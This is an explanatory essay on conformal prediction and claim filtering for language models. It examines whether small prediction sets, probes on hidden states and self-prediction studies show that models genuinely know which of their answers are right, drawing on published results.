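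Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 prompts from each of three collections and checked every claim by hand. They compared five scores. Random numbers and the order of the claims in the answer were the baselines, and an oracle score based on whether each claim was true showed the best possible result. The two practical scores were the confidence rating GPT-4 generated for each claim and the claim's frequency, meaning how many of five further answers supported it.

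The table gives their approximate results for the frequency score. The last column gives an upper limit on the share of claims that random scores could keep. If each claim survives with probability *r* regardless of its truth, an answer with at least one false claim keeps a false claim with probability at least *r*. So *r* can't exceed α/*e*, where *e* is now the share of unfiltered answers containing a false claim.

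| Task | Entirely true before | Entirely true after | Claims kept, frequency score | Most that random scores could keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies (FActScore) | 25% | 80% | 50% | 27% |
| Search queries (Natural Questions) | 75% | 90% | 75% | 40% |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 75% | 90% | 90% | 40% |

The frequency score kept about twice as many claims as random scores could have, so it carried information about which claims were true. The gap is probably larger than the table shows, because the limit overstates how many claims random scores would keep when answers contain several false ones. In the ten-claim example, the limit is 15%, but random scores would actually keep 10.5%.

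The claims kept vary in value. In one published example, a paragraph about Zelma Wilson shrank to the statement that she was an American architect. In another, the final text describes the basketball player Donovan Mitchell as "a person", which was presumably kept as a separate claim. A program that splits answers into many such trivial claims will raise the share kept without making the text more useful.

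### Empty answers

If no claim passes the threshold, the answer is empty, and it counts as true under the guarantee because it contains nothing false. Random scores in the ten-claim example would leave 33% of answers empty. Only 85% of the remaining answers would be entirely true, below the 90% target.

*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes four measures to expose this problem. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means giving the model relevant documents along with the question.) The non-empty rate is the share of outputs with at least one claim left, and non-vacuous factuality is the share of these that are entirely true. Sufficient correctness measures whether the filtered text holds enough correct information to answer the question. Conditional sufficient correctness measures the same thing, but only where the unfiltered answer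 held enough correct information. In the paper's tests on biographies, mathematics and search queries, strict targets often left little useful text.

Rehman and Yeh reported similar measurements in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (October 2026). They tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and the older Llama 3.1 8B as agents that could search Wikipedia up to three times before answering. They took 60 questions from each collection and split them into calibration and test halves 100 times. The results below are for a 95% target. "Supported" means that the model, checking its own answer, judged every claim in it to be supported.

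| Model and questions | Supported before filtering | Non-empty after filtering | Supported among non-empty | Claims kept | Most that random scores could keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, HotpotQA | 81% | 36% | 95% | 24% | 9% |
| GPT-6 Luna, Natural Questions | 65% | 17% | 89% | 11% | 5% |
| GPT-6 Luna, TriviaQA | 85% | 51% | 96% | 43% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 71% | 39% | 93% | 27% | 9% |
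| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 65% | 21% | 91% | 12% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 67% | 60% | 95% | 39% | 10% |

The share of outputs that are non-empty ranges from 17% to 60%. For GPT-6 Luna on Natural Questions, about 98% of outputs count as supported, but this includes the empty outputs, which make up 83% of the total. Of the non-empty outputs, 89% were fully supported, which is below the target.

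The small calibration sets made the filter stricter than necessary. With 30 questions and a 95% target, the threshold is the highest of the 30 recorded scores, so a single false claim with a high score can leave most answers with no claims. Only about 2% to 3% of outputs contained an unsupported claim, well under the permitted 5%. The last column uses these observed rates in place of α, and the filter still kept two to four times as many claims as random scores could have. The scores measured the similarity between claims and retrieved passages, not the model's confidence, so this result provides little evidence about the model's self-knowledge.

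### How the unfiltered error rate affects the comparison

A ranking of models by the share of claims they keep depends heavily on how many errors they originally made. The next table varies the share of true claims, again for answers with ten independent claims and a 90% target.

| Claims that are true | Answers entirely true before filtering | Claims kept, random scores | Claims kept, perfect scores |
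|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 0.5 | 8.0 |
| 90% | 35% | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| 95% | 60% | 2.1 | 9.5 |
| 98% | 82% | 5.2 | 9.8 |
| 99% | 90.4% | 10 | 10 |

In the last row, the answers meet the target without any filtering, so the threshold is minus infinity and every claim is kept, even if the scores are noise. Ranked by share of claims kept, a model like this would place above one whose claims are 90% true and whose scores are perfect. This is another form of model D's advantage over model A.

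In the October results, the order of GPT-6 Luna and Llama 3.1 8B depends on the measure. At an 80% target on TriviaQA, GPT-6 Luna kept 98% of its claims and Llama kept 75%, but 85% of GPT-6 Luna's answers were fully supported before filtering, so its filter needed to remove very little. At the 95% target, GPT-6 Luna still kept slightly more of its claims, while Llama had more non-empty answers. Llama's filter also did better relative to random scores, keeping about four times the most they could have kept, compared with about three times for GPT-6 Luna's. With 60 questions and each model checking its own claims, these results don't reliably rank the two models.

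Answer length also affects the results. On TriviaQA, the two models had nearly the same share of supported claims before filtering, 88% for GPT-6 Luna and 86% for Llama. Yet 85% of GPT-6 Luna's answers were fully supported, compared with 67% of Llama's, probably because Llama's answers contained more claims, any of which could be false. In the 90% row of the table, random scores keep about one claim from a ten-claim answer, and they would also keep about one from a five-claim answer. That is 10% of the claims in the longer answer but 21% in the shorter one, so a model that gives short answers can appear to have better scores.

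Chen and colleagues raised the error rate by replacing a quarter of the true claims with plausible false ones, in both the calibration and the test answers. The scoring rules stayed the same and the filtered texts could still meet their target, but the non-empty rate fell sharply. Because the replacements were designed to be convincing, part of the fall may have come from claims being harder to judge, not just from the additional errors.

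Their conditional measure removes one source of confusion by leaving out questions on which the model's first answer was already inadequate. But the error rate still affects the threshold, so false claims in other answers can cause the filter to delete good ones. Mohri and Hashimoto's comparison avoids both problems. They applied all five scores to the same claims from the same answers, so the unfiltered error rate was identical and any difference in the share kept came from the scores.

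## Whether the knowledge belongs to the model

Average set size depends on the score as well as on the model, so even small sets at matched accuracy don't show which of the two supplied the information. For example, the hypothetical model C is more confident when it guesses than when it knows. It gives 0.9 to one option and 1/30 to each of the others when it guesses, but 0.5 and 1/6 when it knows. Suppose an engineer adds a rule outside the model that swaps these two patterns. Without any change to C itself, the average set at 90% coverage shrinks from 3.6 options to 1.8, the same as for model A, which is more confident when it knows.

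The engineer adds very little information. C is always right when it gives 0.5 and right one time in four when it gives 0.9, so the engineer would need only a handful of labelled questions to learn that C's lower confidence goes with its correct answers. Everything else that separates known answers from guesses comes from C. But anyone who took C's confidence at face value would trust its guesses most. Whether C already knew which of its answers were reliable depends on what counts as the model's own information.

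### Three answers

One answer is that a model's self-knowledge is what it reports, in words or in the probabilities of its answers. Most users have no other information to rely on, and a warning they never see can't help them. There is also some evidence that reports can reflect what happens inside a model. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) inserted representations into models' internal activations and examined how the models' self-reports changed. It concludes that current models have at least a limited, functional form of introspective awareness.

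On this view, C has no self-knowledge, and its reports are worse than useless. Models whose reports fail for a trivial reason are harder to judge. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), models replied "yes" or "no" when asked whether candidate answers were valid. The gap between a model's raw scores for the two words ranked valid answers above invalid ones with an accuracy of 0.887 to 0.980, where 1 is perfect. The replies were often wrong because the cutoff between "yes" and "no" was in the wrong place, and moving it fixed them. These models knew little unless the scores behind the replies also count as reports, in which case they knew nearly everything.

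Another answer is that a model knows whatever information its hidden states contain, even if it doesn't report it. Hidden states are the lists of numbers that a model's layers compute on the way to an answer, and a probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read information from them. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case for this view in *Inside-Out*. They sampled answers from three open models, 1,000 for each of about 1,700 factual questions. They paired right answers with wrong ones and measured how often each scoring method ranked the right answer higher. A linear probe did better than every method based on the models' outputs, with an average relative improvement of 40%. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer first even though the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

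The size of this hidden surplus is disputed. It was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, and in the yes-or-no experiments a probe added 0.076 to the ranking measure for a model with 0.6 billion parameters but 0.008 for one with 8 billion. The surplus is also limited to knowledge about answers. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports that hidden states encode both the right option and the option the model will choose, and that the two often differ. Such a model has information that could correct its mistakes, but it may have no signal that it is about to make one.

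The harder problem for this view is that hidden states also contain the question. A chemist who could recover the wording of the atmosphere question from a model's hidden states could answer it without any other input, but the knowledge of chemistry would be the chemist's. Researchers prefer linear probes partly because such simple classifiers can compute little on their own. Even so, a linear probe can learn from labelled examples that a model tends to fail on chemistry, a fact the model itself may not use.

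A stricter version of the view counts only information that the model itself uses. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested for such use by altering models' internal activations. This changed how often the models declined to answer, and changes in confidence accounted for 67% of the effect. By this standard, C would deserve credit if it declined more often when guessing, even if it gave its guesses a probability of 0.9.

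The remaining answer is that the knowledge belongs to the whole system, including the score. This fits conformal prediction well, because the coverage guarantee and the set sizes are both properties of the system. It also leads naturally to the conclusion that C has self-knowledge only when combined with the rule. Gekhman and colleagues move toward this view by defining what a model knows relative to a method of scoring its answers.

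A system can contain knowledge that its language model lacks. If each option's score comes from an answer key, the prediction sets will be perfect even if the model produces gibberish. Chen and colleagues found a less extreme case in their tests of claim filtering, where small programs that check whether a reference text supports a claim matched or beat language models' confidence ratings with less than a hundredth of the computation. Because these programs rely on the reference text, a high share of claims kept doesn't show whether the model that wrote them could tell which were true.

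The whole-system answer therefore correctly describes what set size measures, but it can't support the argument from set size, because that argument's conclusion is about the model. That conclusion requires showing that the information came from the model and would not have been available without it.

### Scores from hidden layers

*Beyond Surface Statistics* tests how much set size depends on whether the score uses a model's outputs or its internal states. The researchers sample several answers to each question. At every layer, they measure how much less surprising an answer's words are when the question is present than when it is absent, then add up these differences across layers. They rescale the totals so that the lowest sample for each question gets 0 and the highest gets 1, then average over the samples that give the same answer. The final score is the mean of this average and the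 answer's frequency. If 30 out of 50 samples choose option C and their rescaled totals average 0.8, option C scores (0.8 + 0.6)/2 = 0.7, which gives a nonconformity score of 0.3.

The table gives the average set sizes from the experiment that changed only the score and used different MMLU-Pro subjects for calibration and testing. SConU-Pro is an earlier method that uses only outputs.

| Model | SConU-Pro | Hidden-layer score |
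|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 2.03 | 1.68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.10 | 1.74 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.18 | 1.82 |
| Vicuna-13B | 2.24 | 1.87 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 2.31 | 1.91 |
| Average | 2.17 | 1.80 |

The smaller sets also missed fewer right answers, so lower coverage does not explain their size. Switching from SConU-Pro to the hidden-layer score reduced each model's average set size by 0.35 to 0.40 options, more than the 0.28 gap between the first and last models under SConU-Pro. The last model therefore has smaller sets with the hidden-layer score than the first has with SConU-Pro.

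A ranking that gives each model one number therefore ranks each model together with the score used. The models keep the same order in both columns, which is reassuring for comparisons that use one score throughout but doesn't help when comparing averages from different papers. The benchmark by Ye and colleagues uses two scores, but both come from output probabilities, so it can't show whether a model low in the table has useful information in its hidden layers.

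The benefit was smaller on medical exam questions when the calibration and test questions came from the same collection. The average prediction set size fell from 1.70 to 1.63 options for Qwen-2.5-7B and from 1.64 to 1.58 for Llama-3.1-8B. On TriviaQA, where the models answered in their own words, it fell by 0.32 for both.

These results are weaker evidence about self-knowledge than they may seem. Half of the score is answer frequency, which is measured from the model's outputs. The rescaling also gives the best sample for every question a 1, which removes most of what the layers might show about whether one question is safer than another. The layers then mainly improve the ranking of answers to the same question, and a better ranking can produce small sets without any self-knowledge, as it does for model D.

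### Knowing oneself and knowing which questions are hard

Confidence can also separate right answers from wrong ones because some questions are harder for everyone. Suppose half the questions in a four-option test are easy and half are hard. A model gets 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones right, for an overall accuracy of 70%. When it is wrong, the other three options are equally likely to be correct. Someone who knows these two percentages and can tell easy questions from hard ones can give the model's answers a 0.9 probability of being correct on easy questions and 0.5 on hard ones, without ever examining the model's confidence.

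This outsider's figures have an AUROC of 0.74 and also produce small sets. The model's picks alone give 70% coverage at one option per question, and adding four fifths of the other options on the hard questions raises coverage to 90%. The sets then average 1 + 0.5 × 3 × 0.8 = 2.2 options, compared with 3.0 for the rank-only baseline. So even a gain over that baseline, which corrects for accuracy, can come entirely from knowing which questions are hard.

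Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, used a text encoder with 22.7 million parameters to predict whether Llama-3-8B would answer correctly. Its only input was the question, yet without access to Llama it achieved an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.83 on six real question collections. A predictor can do well on such collections by recognising a question's topic and format, because some topics are harder for Llama than others and yes-or-no questions are easier to guess.

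Seo and colleagues subtract the encoder's result from that of a probe on Llama's hidden states and treat the difference as self-awareness. On ParaRel, a collection of short factual questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.89 and the encoder 0.83, a difference of 0.06. When they trained on some topics and tested on others, the probe fell to 0.70 and the encoder to 0.58, so the difference grew to about 0.13. In that harder test, a simple confidence score from the model's output probabilities reached 0.73, higher than the probe, when the model was instructed to answer in one word. The subtraction probably overstates self-awareness because such a small encoder may miss signs of difficulty that a larger outside model would detect.

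Whether sensitivity to difficulty counts as self-knowledge is partly a matter of definition. A student who expects to fail a calculus exam because nearly everyone fails it has a true and useful belief about their own prospects. Likewise, a model that is less confident on hard questions has information about which of its answers are reliable, even if an outsider has it too. The outsider's success rules out the stronger claim that the confidence reveals something particular to this model, such as a memory of one fact and not another. People who read small sets as evidence that a model "knows what it doesn't know" usually seem to mean the stronger claim.

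### A test with an outsider

The stronger claim can be tested by giving someone else the job of supplying the confidence:

1. Keep the model's answers and its ranking of the options within each question.
2. Replace its confidence in its top answer with an outsider's estimate of the chance that this answer is right, and share the remaining probability among the other options in the same proportions as before. The outsider can be another language model or a simple predictor of difficulty.
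3. Calibrate again at the same coverage and compare the average set sizes.

The model's own confidence adds something the outsider lacks only if the model's sets are smaller than the outsider's. Even then, the advantage means little unless the outsider is strong. The first step matters because an outsider who also ranked the options could produce small sets just by knowing the answers.

In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four models grade summaries from 1 to 5 and built a conformal set of grades around each verdict. When one judge's set was wide, the other judges' sets for the same summary tended to be wide too. The average correlation in width between judges was 0.38 for fluency, 0.32 for consistency and 0.36 for relevance, but only 0.10 for coherence. Gupta and Kumar conclude that width reflects how hard a document is to grade rather than noise from a particular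 judge.

The correlations between judges' set widths are consistent with shared difficulty, but shared opinions about quality are a simpler possible explanation. Each set contains every grade within a fixed distance of the judge's own grade, so for a given judge and criterion, width depends only on how close the grade is to an end of the scale. If the distance is 2, a grade of 3 produces the full set from 1 to 5, while a grade of 5 produces only 3, 4 and 5. Two judges who both give a summary top marks will therefore both have narrow sets, whether or not the summary was easy to grade.

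Researchers have tested outsiders more directly, mostly by comparing how well they predict right answers rather than by comparing set sizes. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) raised the issue early, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They trained models to estimate, before answering, the probability that they knew the answer, and asked whether this estimate reflected more than the question's difficulty. They compared two models with the same architecture and 12 billion parameters, trained on different text. There were 650 TriviaQA questions that only the first model answered correctly and 826 that only the second did.

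| | Questions only A gets right | Questions only B gets right |
|---|---|---|
| A's average estimate | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| B's average estimate | 0.41 | 0.48 |

Each model gave higher estimates for the questions it could answer, although the differences were only about six percentage points. If the estimates reflected only difficulty, both models should have given higher estimates for the same group of questions.

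In a second experiment, Kadavath and colleagues trained each model to predict both its own results and the other's. B predicted B's results better than A did, with an AUROC of 0.87 against 0.85, but the two models predicted A's results equally well, at 0.86. The researchers describe these findings as mixed but encouraging.

### Where outsiders do as well

Later studies with larger models have often found that a model has no advantage in predicting its own correctness. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Llama3-70B to predict whether it would answer MMLU questions correctly. Its predictions were right 77.6% of the time, compared with 78.2% for Qwen2.5-72B, which was trained to make the same predictions about Llama3-70B. The comparison is not decisive, because Llama3-70B answers about 78% of MMLU questions correctly and always predicting success would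 have done about as well as either model.

When the predictors could also see Llama's answers, Qwen judged them better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subjects, which lets it check the answers. They also trained a model with 8 billion parameters on the past results of eight models. On MMLU, its AUROC was 0.265 higher than that of Llama3-70B's own confidence. The trained model had the benefit of thousands of graded answers, whereas Llama gave its confidence unaided. Still, the result shows that a good record of a model's past performance can predict its correctness better than the model's own confidence does.

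An outsider may not even need the record to judge a model's answers. *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (2023) found that a second model's probabilities predicted whether an answer was right better than the confidence the first model stated in words. Even the probabilities of Llama 2 13B, a much weaker model than some of those it assessed, did about as well as their stated confidence or better. This counts against stated confidence in particular, because the paper compared one model's words with another's probabilities.

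*Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) found that probes on hidden states predicted how accurate a model would be on different kinds of visual question. For GLM-4.6V-Flash, the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy, adjusted for other factors, was 0.44 with a probe on its own states and 0.35 and 0.33 with probes on two other models. The 0.09 advantage over the better of those two had a confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.28, so the test neither establishes an advantage nor rules out a moderate one.

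### Where a model has an advantage

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for many of these null results. Models tend to be right on the same questions, about 80% of the time for facts and 75% for mathematics in the paper's data. If one model's hidden states show that it remembers a fact, another model probably remembers it too, so a probe on the first model predicts the second model's success without any information about the second. Both models could therefore have private signs of what they remember, and the usual test would still find no difference.

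To get around this, they trained probes on all the questions but compared them only on those where one model was right and the other wrong. Their main tests used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On factual questions, probes on a model's own states now did better than probes on other models in all nine combinations of model and question collection. The advantage was small, ranging from 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC on TriviaQA after they added a model with 32 billion parameters. There was no advantage on mathematics, and probes on other models usually did better on one collection of school problems.

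Looking only at disagreements handicaps the outsider, because any sign that the outsider knows the answer is then misleading. This makes the size of the model's advantage hard to interpret, but the handicap alone does not seem to explain the advantage, since the same selection produced none in mathematics. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that success on factual questions depends on what a particular model has memorised, while success in mathematics depends more on the structure of the problem, which is available to any model. If so, prediction sets based on an outsider's confidence should be about as small as those based on the model's own confidence on a mathematics test, and slightly larger on a test of facts.

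Another way to remove difficulty is to hold the question fixed. When a model answers the same question several times and is right only sometimes, difficulty can't explain the difference between its attempts. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) applies this idea to models that pass their computations through the same layers repeatedly. Before the model stated an answer, its hidden states helped to predict whether it would be right. This benefit appeared about three times as large when the comparison didn't account for difficulty. On a logic task, some of the signal remained when the question was held fixed. A follow-up on another version of the model was inconclusive. A probe that read the hidden states scored the right attempt higher than the wrong one in 57% of 102 pairs, with an interval from 46% to 67%.

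Studies of whether models can predict their own behaviour in general are just as divided. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-70B to predict features of its own replies, such as the second character or whether a number would be even. It was 17 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o, a stronger model trained on the same facts about Llama. The advantage disappeared on more complex tasks, such as predicting a feature of a long story. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), models' explanations of their own behaviour helped others predict that behaviour more accurately than outside models' explanations did, even when the outside models were stronger.

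However, *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found no consistent advantage for a model predicting itself, and suggests that general ability matters at least as much. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gave models a record of their own past behaviour. Their predictions correlated at 0.19 with their later behaviour, while those of an outside analyst, Claude Sonnet 4, correlated at 0.28 using the same record. These four studies bear only indirectly on set size because none is mainly about right and wrong answers, and a model that can predict the second character of its reply might still be unable to predict whether the reply is true.

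### Training models to know what they know

Training might teach a model to report any information in its hidden states that its reports leave out. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, asked models TriviaQA questions and, in a separate conversation, whether they knew the answers. They made many copies of each model with small random changes to its weights. A copy earned two points for a right answer that it said it knew, one for any answer that it said it didn't know, and none for a wrong answer that it said it knew. They then moved the original weights towards those of the highest-scoring copies and repeated the process.

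The result was measured with a version of d′ for judgements about one's own answers. It compares how often a model reports knowing the answer when it is right and when it is wrong. A score of 0 means that these reports don't help predict whether the answer is right.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | d′ before | d′ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 42.9% | 41.9% | 0.20 | 0.93 |
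| Qwen2.5-3B | 35.7% | 51.2% | 0.29 | 1.02 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4% | 60.7% | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Gemma3-4B | 46.5% | 55.6% | 0.04 | 0.92 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 53.7% | 55.6% | 0.20 | 0.89 |

In the first and last rows, accuracy hardly changed while d′ rose more than fourfold, so better answers can't explain much of the improvement in those two models. For comparison, Gemini 3 Flash answered 92.7% of the questions correctly and said it knew the answer 96.3% of the time. Its claims matched its results on 90.7% of questions, mostly because it was often right and often said "yes", but its d′ was only 0.68.

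Park and colleagues also tried to rule out the possibility that the model was relying on how difficult a question is. They taught a model invented facts, trained it to judge its own knowledge using only TriviaQA, and then asked whether it knew the invented facts. Its judgements about them improved too. General familiarity with a topic helps less here, because the model has to judge whether it has learned a particular fact.

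On one of the three views of ownership, self-knowledge is what a model reports, so this training created it. On another, it is information in the internal states, and the training may only have made existing information reportable. There is some evidence for this, since the Qwen models' probabilities of saying "yes" already separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than chance before training. A further control would be to train an outside model on the same record of right and wrong answers, because Xiao and colleagues found that such a record can support good predictions without any access to the model that gave the answers.
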